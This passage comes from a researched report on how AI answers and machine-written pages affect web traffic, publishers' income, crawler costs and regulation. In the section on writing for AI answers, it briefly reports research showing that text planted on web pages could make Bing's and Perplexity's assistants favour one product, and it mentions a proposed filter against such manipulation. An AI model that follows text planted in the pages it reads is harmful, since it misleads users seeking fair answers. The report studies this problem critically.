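
Zhao and Berman suggest that AI answers mentioned the blocking sites less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. This is hard to accept as a full explanation because chatbots in 2023 answered mostly from what they had learned in training, and blocking a crawler removes nothing from a finished model. With only 30 sites, some other change at a few of them could also have affected the result. The study is better evidence that blocking failed to bring readers back than that it drove them away.

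The news sites also changed their pages after ChatGPT's release. The number of page elements that hold article text fell by 31% relative to 100 large retail sites, though this result is only borderline significant. Components for advertising and tracking readers rose by 50%. Publishers may have been trying to earn more from each remaining visit, in which case readers who still click through get a worse page. These figures measure how the pages are built, not how much journalism the publishers produced. The number of article URLs fell moderately, so there is no sign that publishers used AI to flood their sites with text.

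Job advertisements showed no sign that publishers were moving away from journalism either. Advertisements fell overall after the pandemic, but those for writers and editors fell more slowly than the rest, so their share rose. But advertisements don't show how many people a newsroom employs, since a publisher can advertise for a reporter in the same year that it lays off ten.

### Cuts and closures

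Some publishers have reported much greater damage. Business Insider's traffic from unpaid search results fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026, citing the "decimation of search traffic". *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports that the music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for a 70% drop in its advertising revenue, and that the travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90% of its traffic. UCLA Anderson Review says the blog lost half its traffic in 2024, so the two figures may cover different periods.

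AI summaries alone probably can't explain losses this large. Agarwal and Sen's result implies that a typical site would lose only 38% of its search visits even if every search showed a summary. Individual sites can lose more, particularly those that used to appear first in the results. But Business Insider's figures start seven months before ChatGPT's release and two years before AI Overviews, so they may include losses that came before either.

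Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024, which could have moved some sites down the page. Zhao and Berman found that direct visits to large news sites (those not made through a link) were already falling before AI Overviews, while visits from search were steady. Figures from Seer Interactive, cited in UCLA Anderson Review, show that the share of people who clicked an unpaid result fell by 41% in a year even on searches without an AI Overview, though it isn't clear why.

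The closures are real, but websites also close in ordinary years, so a list of closures can't show how many AI caused. A better test would compare closure rates between sites whose subjects often trigger AI summaries and similar sites whose subjects rarely do.

### The cost of serving crawlers

Websites are losing readers while also paying to send pages to crawlers. The bandwidth Wikimedia uses for images and video grew by 50% after January 2024, largely because of programs collecting images for AI models, according to a Wikimedia Foundation post republished in The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper.

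Crawlers cost more to serve than people do. Wikimedia stores copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, who mostly request the same pages. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which Wikimedia has to serve from its main data centres at greater expense. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reported that bots make up about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. An average bot view therefore causes about three and a half times as much of this traffic as a human one. Some of these bots don't belong to AI companies. The Pew Research Center counted more than 88 billion non-human views of Wikipedia in 2025, a total that includes ordinary web crawlers.

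Search engines used to send sites visitors in return for this cost. According to a figure Henner cites from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, Anthropic's crawlers fetched nearly 50,000 pages for each visitor Anthropic sent back. Suppose a crawled page is 100 kilobytes and bandwidth costs five cents a gigabyte. Serving 50,000 pages then costs 25 cents, and the one visitor earns the site in the earlier example one cent.

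The ratio of pages crawled to readers sent back shows how one-sided the exchange is, but it doesn't measure the burden on sites, because a crawler that fetches very few pages can still have a high ratio. The ratio also depends on the provider's business, since a company that sells mainly to software developers sends few readers to any site, however well its assistant links to sources.

Crawlers can be a particular problem for open-source projects, which publish software that anyone may use and change, and which often have little money for servers. Techdirt reported that many were struggling with the load. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* shows that crawlers also target the sites where the foundation's programmers track bugs and review code, which can slow their work.

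There is much less evidence on whether AI has reduced contributions to open-source software. AI may even increase them by making programmers faster. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) reports that after Italy banned ChatGPT, programmers there became less likely to release new software than those in France and Austria. But more releases don't necessarily mean better software, and someone still has to maintain what is released.

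### When AI would weaken its own supply

A small model with invented figures shows when the loop does harm. Let K be the amount of useful, current material on the public web, scaled so that K = 1 without AI. Each year a fraction d of this material goes out of date, and without AI, people write just enough to replace it.

AI diverts a share r × K of visits, because its answers are more attractive when it has more material to draw on. The number s, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly writing depends on visits, and g is how much AI multiplies each writer's useful output. In a year, people write

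new material = d × g × (1 − s × r × K)

The amount of material settles where this equals d × K, the amount that goes out of date. Solving for K gives

K = g / (1 + g × s × r)

If r is 0.5, s is 0.8 and AI doesn't make writers more productive, K settles at about 0.71, meaning the amount of useful material on the web falls by 29%. The decline stops there because AI answers get worse as material disappears, which sends some readers back to websites. If readers don't notice the worse answers and AI keeps diverting half of all visits, K falls further, to 0.6.

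The supply doesn't shrink if writers become productive enough to make up for the lost visits, which requires

g ≥ 1 / (1 − s × r)

In the example, each writer would have to produce two thirds more useful material. The supply is also safe if s is close to zero, as it may be for government statistics or a company's instructions for its own products, whose authors don't depend on visits for income. Payments from AI providers to publishers would also lower s.

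The harm would take time to appear. After five years, K falls to 0.77 if a fifth of the material goes out of date each year, but only to 0.96 if 2% does. Coverage of software and news would therefore suffer long before coverage of history. The actual decline might be less smooth than the model's, because a site with fixed costs can close all at once, and a forum can empty quickly once people stop getting answers.

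Providers also have sources of material that the model leaves out. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that companies can learn from their users' conversations, which rivals can't see. The knowledge that programmers used to post in public would then still improve ChatGPT, but competitors and people who don't use AI could no longer get it. AI models can also improve at programming by writing code and running it to see whether it works. They became far better at programming during the three years in which Stack Overflow lost most of its questions, so the loss hasn't visibly held them back. Local news has no such substitute, because a model can describe what happened at a council meeting only if someone attends and publishes an account.

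## Machine-written pages and content made to sway AI answers

AI answers make it harder for some websites to pay their writers, and cheap AI text lets others do without writers. A page makes money once

visits × earnings per visit > cost of the page

Suppose each visit earns one cent from ads, as on the small website in the previous section. An article that costs $200 to commission needs 20,000 visits to break even. At the first section's hypothetical prices, a model writes a 1,000-token article for half a cent, so a single visit pays for it. The owner can then publish on every subject people might search for, instead of guessing which ones they will.

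*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found 18 sites that shared one advertising account and had together published over 290,000 posts. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single invented author. At half a cent a post, the text would cost about $1,450. If the average post got ten visits a year, the sites would earn $29,000.

### Who pays for it

Much of the money from machine-written sites comes from advertising. In a study by He and Govindan, 16.9% of mostly machine-written sites carried ads from AdSense, Google's programme for placing ads on other people's websites, compared with 12.1% of other sites. The machine-written sites were less likely to ask for subscriptions or donations (3.1% against 8.6%), which suggests that they earn their money from one-time visitors. Some machine-written sites had no ads. One group of 32 near-identical sites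 instead carried links sold through a Russian network to customers who wanted to rise in search rankings. Many machine-written sites aren't spam, however. Plumbers and clinics also use AI to write their service pages.

Social and video platforms also pay for attention. YouTube gives creators in its partner programme 55% of the ad revenue from ordinary videos and 45% from short ones, whatever the videos cost to make. In 2024, 404 Media traced many of the strange AI images on Facebook to people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines whom Meta was paying bonuses for popular posts. A platform that sells ads beside such posts has less reason to remove them while people keep looking at them.

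In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched Sora, an app with a similar feed. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) described Sora as an attempt to capture attention and possibly advertising money. Sora's downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November, according to iAfrica. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app, and access ended on April 26 (*OpenAI Exits Video Generation*). OpenAI cited growing demand for computing, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) called the product unprofitable.

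Sora shows that the economics of spam fail when content is expensive to generate. Video takes far more computing than text, and OpenAI was paying for it without an established advertising business like Meta's to cover the cost. Meta's help pages still listed a separate app for Vibes, its competitor to Sora, in the spring of 2026, but the company hadn't published usage figures when it began testing that app, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI's Sora*.

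### How much of the web is machine-written?

Recent estimates of how much web content is AI-written run from 10% to 50%, largely because researchers count different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study, covering 5.1 million pages in many languages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covers only English pages, and Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers only new English articles. All three, like He and Govindan's study, sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

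| Source | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with AI-written or AI-edited text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with significant signs of AI authorship | July 2026 | 10% |
| Graphite | New English articles written mainly by AI | Early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English sites written mostly by AI | January to July 2026 | 21% |

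Every estimate depends on software that guesses whether a text came from a model. Such a detector misses some AI text and flags some human text, so

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms by running their main detector on pages from before 2022. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages. On test sets, it caught about 72.5% of fully AI-written English text. Given those error rates, if it flagged 25% of English pages today, the true share of AI-written pages would be about 30%. The researchers' full model combines two detectors and adjusts for language, length and type of site.

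The reported margin of error, less than one percentage point either way, looks too small. The detector caught only 36% of AI text in other languages, in a test that used models from around 2023. If it catches a different share of today's AI text, the estimate for those languages could be far off.

Bestvater and colleagues used the same detector, but their 10% is far below the 33% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English pages alone. Missed text by itself explains little of the gap. Even if the detector missed a quarter of AI text and wrongly flagged 1% of human text, the true share would be only about 12%. Bestvater and colleagues probably set a stricter threshold, which would exclude more of the lightly edited pages. They found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, but the Pew Research Center notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and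 these aren't a random sample.

Graphite, a search-marketing firm, sampled 55,400 articles and averaged the results of three AI-text detectors. The AI-written share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near half since early 2025. But Visokay and colleagues found that the AI-written share of all pages was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 before 2025. A steady share of new articles can't easily explain that faster growth, so other kinds of page, such as product and service descriptions, may be catching up.

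The true figures may also be higher because the output of new models is harder to detect. The method He and Govindan used wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites and caught nearly all the AI-built sites they made in 2025. In September 2026 they made 67 more with an updated website builder, and it caught none.

### What people see

A published page may go unread. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages on the least connected 90% of sites, which few important sites link to, compared with 11.6% of pages on the few hundred best-connected sites.

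Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. Graphite's detector flagged 14% of the articles there as AI-written, and 7% of those in first place. It wrongly flags 4.2% of human-written articles, so the corrected figures are about 10% and 3%. AI text was therefore far less common in Google's results than among new articles, half of which are AI-written.

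Bing seems to filter less. In 2025, the researchers He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on it, and 44% returned at least one mostly machine-written site in the top ten results. These sites ranked almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11 for the rest.

AI assistants cite machine-written pages too. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four assistants and ran the cited pages through a detector of AI-generated text. About 16% of the pages it could check appeared to be AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure seems to count pages whose text the researchers couldn't retrieve, so its real share may be nearer 10%. The detector also missed nearly a third of articles from sites that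 journalists had identified as AI-written. The researchers didn't check whether the AI-written pages were accurate.

### Writing for the machine that writes the answer

Sellers also write pages, by hand or with AI, to influence an assistant's answers, which the industry calls generative engine optimisation. The assistant first searches for pages and then picks a few to cite, so a seller's page must be both found and chosen. *What Drives AI Citations? (2026)* reports that the industry mostly recommends adding question-and-answer blocks, summary boxes, author details and labels that software can read. Some companies publish "best of" lists that put their own product first.

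The rewards of swaying AI answers could be large even though few people click the links in them. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization (2026)* cites an analysis in which visitors from AI search were 23 times as likely to become customers as visitors from ordinary search. That ratio is too high to assume for most businesses, but it explains the interest in influencing these answers.

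Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) found in *GEO* that adding statistics, quotations and references to a page raised its visibility in AI answers by up to about 40%, while repeating keywords did little. They measured visibility by how much of the answer draws on the page and how early the page appears in it. When every page used the references method, pages ranked fifth more than doubled their visibility and the top-ranked pages lost about 30%, so much of the gain comes from visibility that other pages lose. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes software that learns which content an AI assistant favors and rewrites pages to match. It beat earlier methods without making the answers less useful.

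Some of this improves the web, since a page with real statistics and references is often better. Other methods only manipulate the model. Fredrik Nestaas and colleagues (2024) showed that text planted on a web page could make Bing's and Perplexity's assistants favour one product over its competitors. They compared the result to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by manipulating the model but the answers get worse for everyone when all sellers do it. Sellers can't be sure of success, because citations also depend on what the model learned in training and how it searches, which outsiders can't see and which can change from week to week.

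Optimised pages could also make answers more alike. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) reported that in simulations by Graphite, models that relied on AI-written sources became more likely to recommend the same things. Graphite sells advice on visibility in AI answers, and a simulation can't show that real answers have become more alike.

### An audit of Google's AI Overviews

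*Measuring Google AI Overviews* is the most detailed study of what Google's summaries cite and how accurately they report it. The researchers ran trending American searches in spring 2026, and 13.7% produced a summary. Agarwal and Sen's participants saw one on 42% of their searches. The rates differ partly because half the trending searches were about sports, where summaries were less common. Across topics, rates ranged from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies.

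The audit scored sites' reliability from 0 to 1, using ratings by experts and the public, and compared the summaries' sources with the ordinary results for the same searches.

| Ordinary results compared | Score of the summary's sources | Score of the ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

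The summaries drew on more reliable sites than the results page as a whole, partly because they cited social media much less. But the first few links were slightly more reliable than the summaries' sources, and the first link lost the most clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The reliability scores covered only about 60% of the summaries' sources and half of the ordinary results.

The researchers then had an AI model split the summaries into 98,020 claims and check each one against the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with each other on 1.4%. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

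Some of the 11% may reflect limits in the audit. The researchers couldn't check claims against social media posts, and if those posts supported every claim counted as unsupported in the summaries that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather figures often changed before the researchers fetched the page. An unsupported claim can also be true, and a source that supports a claim can be wrong. Sources supported 94.8% of claims in health summaries, a higher share than average.

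With about 13 claims per summary, an 11% rate means the average summary has more than one unsupported claim. But 42% of summaries had none, compared with the roughly 22% expected if unsupported claims were spread at random, so these claims cluster in particular summaries.

### How other audits compare

Other audits report much higher failure rates, partly because they count whole answers rather than individual statements. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models on medical questions and found that the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of responses. By that measure, 58% of Google's summaries were not fully supported. Counted by statement, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements with web search were unsupported, compared with 11% of Google's. Google's summaries probably stay closer to their sources, but the audits also used different questions and models of different ages.

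In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters reviewed about 3,000 AI answers to news questions. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, most often with sources. News is harder than most subjects because facts change, and the journalists' employers compete with AI answers for readers.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites an earlier study by Sinan Aral and colleagues, which found that the summaries' sources were less credible than ordinary search results. That study sorted sites into broad classes instead of scoring each one. The newer audit's result reverses when it compares only the top few links, so neither study's finding holds for every way people use the results page.

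### Spammers, advertising and AI companies

None of these audits shows that AI answers have got worse, because each covered only one period. The amount of machine-written text has clearly grown, but AI companies stand to earn little from spam. At the prices above, the owner of 290,000 posts would have paid a model provider less than $1,500 in total. Spammers get most of their money from advertisers, link buyers and platforms that pay for views.

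Google takes a share of the AdSense revenue on machine-written pages and also decides how high they rank, which gives it a motive to tolerate them. But AI articles made up a much smaller share of its search results than of new articles on the web, which suggests that Google was not promoting them for ad revenue.

Google's commercial choices bear more directly on the unsupported claims in its summaries. The audit found that a summary's accuracy had little to do with how reliable its sources were, so removing spam wouldn't solve the problem. Google decides how often to show summaries and how much computing to use to check them. Outsiders don't know whether a more expensive model would make fewer mistakes, so they can't tell how many errors come from saving money and how many from the limits of the technology.

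### What platforms have done about it

In March 2024, Google banned the mass production of pages meant to manipulate its rankings, whether people or machines wrote them. It later said low-quality, unoriginal content in its results had fallen by 45%, but it didn't publish the data. Figures from Graphite are consistent with the ban having some success. Graphite found AI articles in 12% of Google's results in May 2024 and 14% in June 2025, although it changed detectors in between. It thinks the AI share of new articles stopped growing because AI articles rank poorly.

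Platforms have also changed whom they pay. In July 2025, YouTube clarified that mass-produced, repetitive videos can't earn ad revenue, and Meta said it would cut the reach and earnings of accounts that keep reposting other people's work. Neither rule bans AI content as such, and neither company has published figures on how much less of it people now see. Some ad networks accept only sites they consider high quality. In a study by He and Govindan, ads from four such networks appeared on 3.7% of mostly machine-written sites and 6.3% of other sites, so these checks keep out only some machine-written sites.

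Detecting machine-written pages more accurately is expensive. He and Govindan spent about $300 to check 100,000 sites with a free detector that misses text from the newest models. A commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages in their trial, but would cost over $100,000 to check as many sites.

AI search services can also screen sources before using them. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation (2026)* proposes giving the model a library of past experience with manipulative pages, so it can discard unreliable results before it writes. Any such filter will reject some honest pages. If 5% of sites were machine-written and a filter caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about one in six of the sites it removed would be human-written.

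## Payments, opt-outs and rules that change the incentives

A website that loses readers to AI answers can ask the AI company for money, withhold its pages, or go to a court or regulator. Users have fewer options, because they often can't tell what is wrong with an answer. Most proposals to protect them rely on disclosure, outside checks or easier switching.

| Remedy | Incentive it changes | Who gains most | Evidence that it works |
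|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing deals | Content stops being free to the provider | Large publishers and forums | Providers do pay, but the sums are small next to the recipients' revenue |
| Charges per crawl or per answer | Each copy or use costs the provider money | Sites that are hard to replace | Very little so far |
| Opt-outs from AI answers | Google can't make AI use a condition of appearing in search | Publishers with exclusive material | Too new to judge |
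| Ad labels and limits on targeting | Hidden influence becomes riskier to sell | Users | Labels made little difference in one experiment |
| Outside audits | Providers are more likely to get caught | Users | Audits find problems, but their effect on providers is unclear |
| Portable chat histories | A provider that lowers quality loses users sooner | Users and rival providers | Worked for phone numbers, untested for AI |

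### What licensing deals pay

Some providers pay for permission to train models on a publisher's content or to use it in answers. The table below compares three deals with the revenue each recipient reported for 2024. The sum for Reddit is from EMARKETER's *Reddit reportedly weighs ending Google content licensing deal*, and the other two are from press reports at the time.

| Deal | Reported payment | Share of the recipient's yearly revenue |
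|---|---|---|
| Google and Reddit, 2024 | About $60 million a year | About 5% |
| Amazon and the New York Times, 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | A little under 1% |
| OpenAI and News Corp, 2024 | Up to $250 million over five years | About 0.5% |

Suppose a publisher earns half its income from ads, and half of that ad income comes from visits through Google. If AI summaries cut those visits by 16%, the average loss implied by Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the publisher would lose 4% of its income. A licence worth 1% of its income would cover a quarter of that loss. Some news sites have had larger falls in traffic, though AI may not explain all of the decline. In the year to June 2026, visits from Google search fell by 23% at Politico, about 25% at CNN and more than 85% at Business Insider, according to Quartz (2026).

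A licence also doesn't replace lost readers. Agarwal and Sen point out that some visitors would have subscribed or come back directly, and that publishers who rely on licence fees become dependent on Google.

Google already pays many publishers. In *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, Erickson counts more than 2,800 partners in News Showcase, which pays for content in Google News, and more than 200 publications in a newer AI pilot. Google is also testing payments to websites whose pages help keep its AI answers current and accurate. Press Gazette reported that Showcase had distributed at least $1 billion since 2020. Split evenly among 2,800 partners over five years, that is about $71,000 per partner a year, roughly the cost of one journalist.

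These payments can strengthen Google's position. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* relayed a report that Google wanted publishers in the AI pilot to grant it broad rights to their content, possibly including the right to train AI on it. Publishers who stayed out would eventually lose the annual fee they received under an older programme.

Reddit has more to bargain with than most sites, because few others have so many first-hand accounts of products, places and illnesses. Its executives want the next Google deal priced by use, according to The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content*. Reddit has also proposed that Google encourage its users to post on Reddit's forums, as Columbia Journalism Review reported. That would address the loss of contributors as well as income. But when news emerged in July that Reddit might cut Google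 off, Reddit's shares fell by about 9% in a few days, apparently because investors thought the company had a lot to lose too.

### Charging by the crawl or by the answer

In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system that charges AI crawlers for each page. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server replies with a price, and the crawler can pay or leave without the page. Unlike robots.txt, Cloudflare can block the crawlers it recognises.

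Setting the price is difficult. The small website in the earlier example lost about $1,600 a month in ad income. If AI crawlers requested 100,000 of its pages a month, it would have to charge 1.6 cents a page to make up the loss. A provider that bought five pages for one answer would pay eight cents, more than 20 times the cost of generating a short answer at the first section's hypothetical prices. The provider would do better to buy each page once, store it and reuse it in thousands of answers, and the site would earn nothing from the reuse.

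A charge per answer avoids this problem. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, each summary reduced visits to websites by about 0.23. If a visit earns one cent from ads, fully compensating the sites that lost visits would take 0.23 cents per summary, shared among them. Google took in about $198 billion from search and related services in 2024 and has reported five trillion searches a year, so it earned roughly four cents a search. Compensation would take about 6% of that. The share would be higher for factual questions, which attract fewer ads and more summaries. Google could probably afford it, but has little reason to pay unless websites can withhold their pages.

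Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard launched in September 2025, lets a site publish its terms in a form crawlers can read, including a price per crawl or per answer. The organisation behind it also offers to negotiate for many sites together, much as royalty societies do for songwriters. In an early report, Columbia Journalism Review noted that no major AI company had committed to honouring the standard. In February 2026, Microsoft opened a marketplace where publishers set terms and earn money according to how much AI products use their content. Joining is voluntary, and no public figures show whether the income makes up for lost visits.

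Small sites gain the least from any of these arrangements because providers can easily replace them. If a hundred websites explain how to boil an egg, an AI answer is no worse when one of them leaves, so a provider has no reason to pay that site, though it would have reason to pay all hundred as a group. The possible substitutes also include sites beyond the first page of search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that nearly 30% of the sites cited in summaries didn't appear among the first-page results for the same search.

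### Britain's opt-out

Before 2026, a website could keep its text out of Google's AI Overviews only by giving up the preview under its ordinary link or leaving Google's results altogether. On June 3, 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to offer a separate opt-out. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) lets publishers withhold pages from the training of Google's models and from grounding, which is when a model is given the text of web pages to write an answer from. Google can't lower a site's ordinary ranking for opting out. It must also credit sources clearly and show publishers how people engage with their content in AI features. Publishers could then check Google's claims about traffic against their own records.

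In March, after the CMA had proposed the rule, Google announced that it was developing such controls, and it introduced an opt-out worldwide on the day of the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). The timing is fairly good evidence that regulation changed what Google offered. The company had until December 3, 2026, to comply with the order and, according to a CMA summary from August, three more months for controls over single pages.

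Control over single pages matters because it would let a newspaper withhold its investigations and leave its match reports available. Google objected that such control would require constant crawling and give users an inconsistent service. The CMA saw no evidence that Google would need to crawl more, and Google later confirmed that the controls were feasible.

The order doesn't require Google to remove pages from models already trained on them, and Google can still use withheld text that appears in open-source datasets. It also doesn't have to offer separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because the CMA thought more options might make the choice too complicated. Google doesn't have to pay publishers either. The CMA expects the opt-out to help them negotiate, and has promised further work on a "fair exchange of value" if necessary.

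### Why opting out doesn't bring readers back

A publisher can withdraw its pages from a summary, but it can't remove the summary from the results page. Agarwal and Sen argue that opting out therefore does little about the main cause of lost visits, which is that people read the answer at the top and stop.

Suppose 1,000 people ask Google a question that any of five sites could answer. Based on the averages from Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the sites would get about 610 clicks (122 each) if Google showed no summary and about 380 (76 each) if it did. If one site opts out, Google writes the summary from the other four. The site that opted out still gets about 76 clicks on its ordinary link but loses any that came through the summary. It gets back to 122 only if all five sites opt out and Google can't find a sixth.

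No site gains by leaving first. All of them might gain by leaving together, but that would be hard for thousands of competing sites to organise, and an agreement to boycott Google could break competition law. A newspaper with an exclusive interview is better placed, because Google has no other source for it until other sites repeat the story.

Agarwal and Sen suggest that regulators also consider the design of the results page, for example by making links to sources more prominent. They see payment for each citation as a useful intermediate step. But it would give publishers no direct contact with readers, and a site that loses visits to a summary that doesn't cite it would receive nothing.

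### Competition cases in Europe, Turkey and the United States

In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' content in AI answers without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse. In July 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use Google's new opt-out and what would persuade them to, Stanciuc reported. Five French trade groups added a complaint in October, three months after AI Overviews arrived in France (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). They published no traffic figures, so outsiders can't yet assess their evidence. The Commission can order changes and fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, but it has no legal deadline (European Interest, *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online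 content use*).

Turkey has gone further than Britain on payment. In an interim order of October 8, 2026, its Competition Board told Google to offer news publishers terms that reflect the economic value of their content. Publishers must also be able to refuse AI use without losing visibility elsewhere on Google. Rijo (2026) reports in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* that the announcement didn't set a deadline, specify a technical method or explain how to calculate the content's value. Compensating publishers for lost ad revenue would produce a much lower figure than giving them a share of Google's search revenue.

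American publishers have had less success. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, and the education company Chegg sued Google, arguing that it used its power in search to force them to supply content for AI answers. Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled in 2024 that Google was a monopolist, dismissed both suits on September 30, 2026. He wrote that the publishers had shown only that they expected search traffic in return for free content, and that "an expectation is not an agreement" (Bryant (2026), in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). Under this ruling, these publishers could not use antitrust law to enforce the open web's informal exchange of content for visitors.

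*Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Judge Mehta expressed some sympathy for publishers but held that antitrust law couldn't substitute for legislation. The plaintiffs can appeal the ruling, which doesn't decide whether Google's use of their content infringes copyright.

### A price for pirated books

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. This is the largest publicly known price for content used in AI. It equals about 9% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

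The settlement pays authors for the pirating of their books, not for training on them. Judge William Alsup had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which requires no permission, but that building a library of pirated copies wasn't. Under that reasoning, a company could buy a $20 copy of each book and owe the authors nothing more. The settlement gives AI companies a strong reason to obtain books legally, but it creates no continuing income for authors and offers little to websites whose pages are free to read.

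### Rules on ads, targeting and manipulation

Consumer law already covers some advertising in AI answers. The European Union bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content and requires search services to disclose paid rankings. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against ads that don't look like ads. These rules make unlabelled native ads legally risky. But labels didn't undo the persuasion in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment. A rule that keeps advertisers' money and instructions from influencing the model's answers would probably protect users better than a label.

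EU privacy law usually requires explicit consent to use sensitive information, such as a person's health or religion. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from using such information to target ads, and from using any personal profile to target ads at minors. It is less clear how far these platform rules apply to private chatbot conversations. Privacy law may explain why Meta initially excluded EU users when it began using AI chats to choose ads. The United States has no comparable federal law. California lets people refuse ads based on their activity across different companies' services, but this does little to stop a provider from using its own chats to target its own ads.

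The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that deceive people, or exploit their age, disability or financial situation, in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that steered people in serious financial trouble towards payday loans might break this rule, but a companion app that kept someone talking for an extra 82 seconds every day probably wouldn't. The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that would deal with manipulative design more directly.

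Laws in New York and California require companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to software and to have safeguards for those who express suicidal thoughts. These laws address some of the worst outcomes but leave companies free to profit from longer conversations. Breaking general consumer law can also be costly. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. An AI company that made subscriptions hard to cancel would face a similar risk, but nobody has shown that the same law would apply to chatbots that flatter their users.

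### Outside audits and portable chat histories

*Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay from the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, proposes stricter rules, which are not law. Providers would have to keep the ad system separate from the answering model and let independent auditors verify this. They could match ads to the current conversation but would need permission to use a personal profile. They would also have to publish their ads in a searchable archive.

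Auditors with access to a provider's records could check things that outsiders can't, such as whether revenue influenced the choice between two versions of a model. This would make it riskier for the provider to degrade answers secretly. But providers change their models often, so an audit from January may reveal little about the product in June. Auditors whom the provider chooses and pays would also have some reason to be lenient.

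If people could take their conversations and stored preferences to a competitor, a provider would risk losing more users by adding ads or cutting quality. This would put pressure on providers without requiring anyone to judge their answers.

EU law gives people the right to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided, and ChatGPT lets users download their chats. But a file of old conversations isn't enough to make switching easy if a rival can't import it or if it leaves out what the first assistant inferred about the user. Easier switching could lower prices. Brian Viard (2007), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, found that prices fell when American businesses could take their toll-free numbers to another phone company. Chat histories are much more sensitive than phone numbers, though, so making them easy to transfer would also create a new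 opportunity for fraud.

### The case against intervention

Google defends AI Overviews as a lawful improvement to its product, according to The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren't Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026). The defense has some merit, because nobody owns simple facts such as how long to boil an egg, and a quick answer saves the reader a visit to a page full of ads. Agarwal and Sen warn that opt-outs could make such answers worse if many good publishers withdrew. Sites that want to influence the answers would have no reason to opt out, so summaries might rely on them more.

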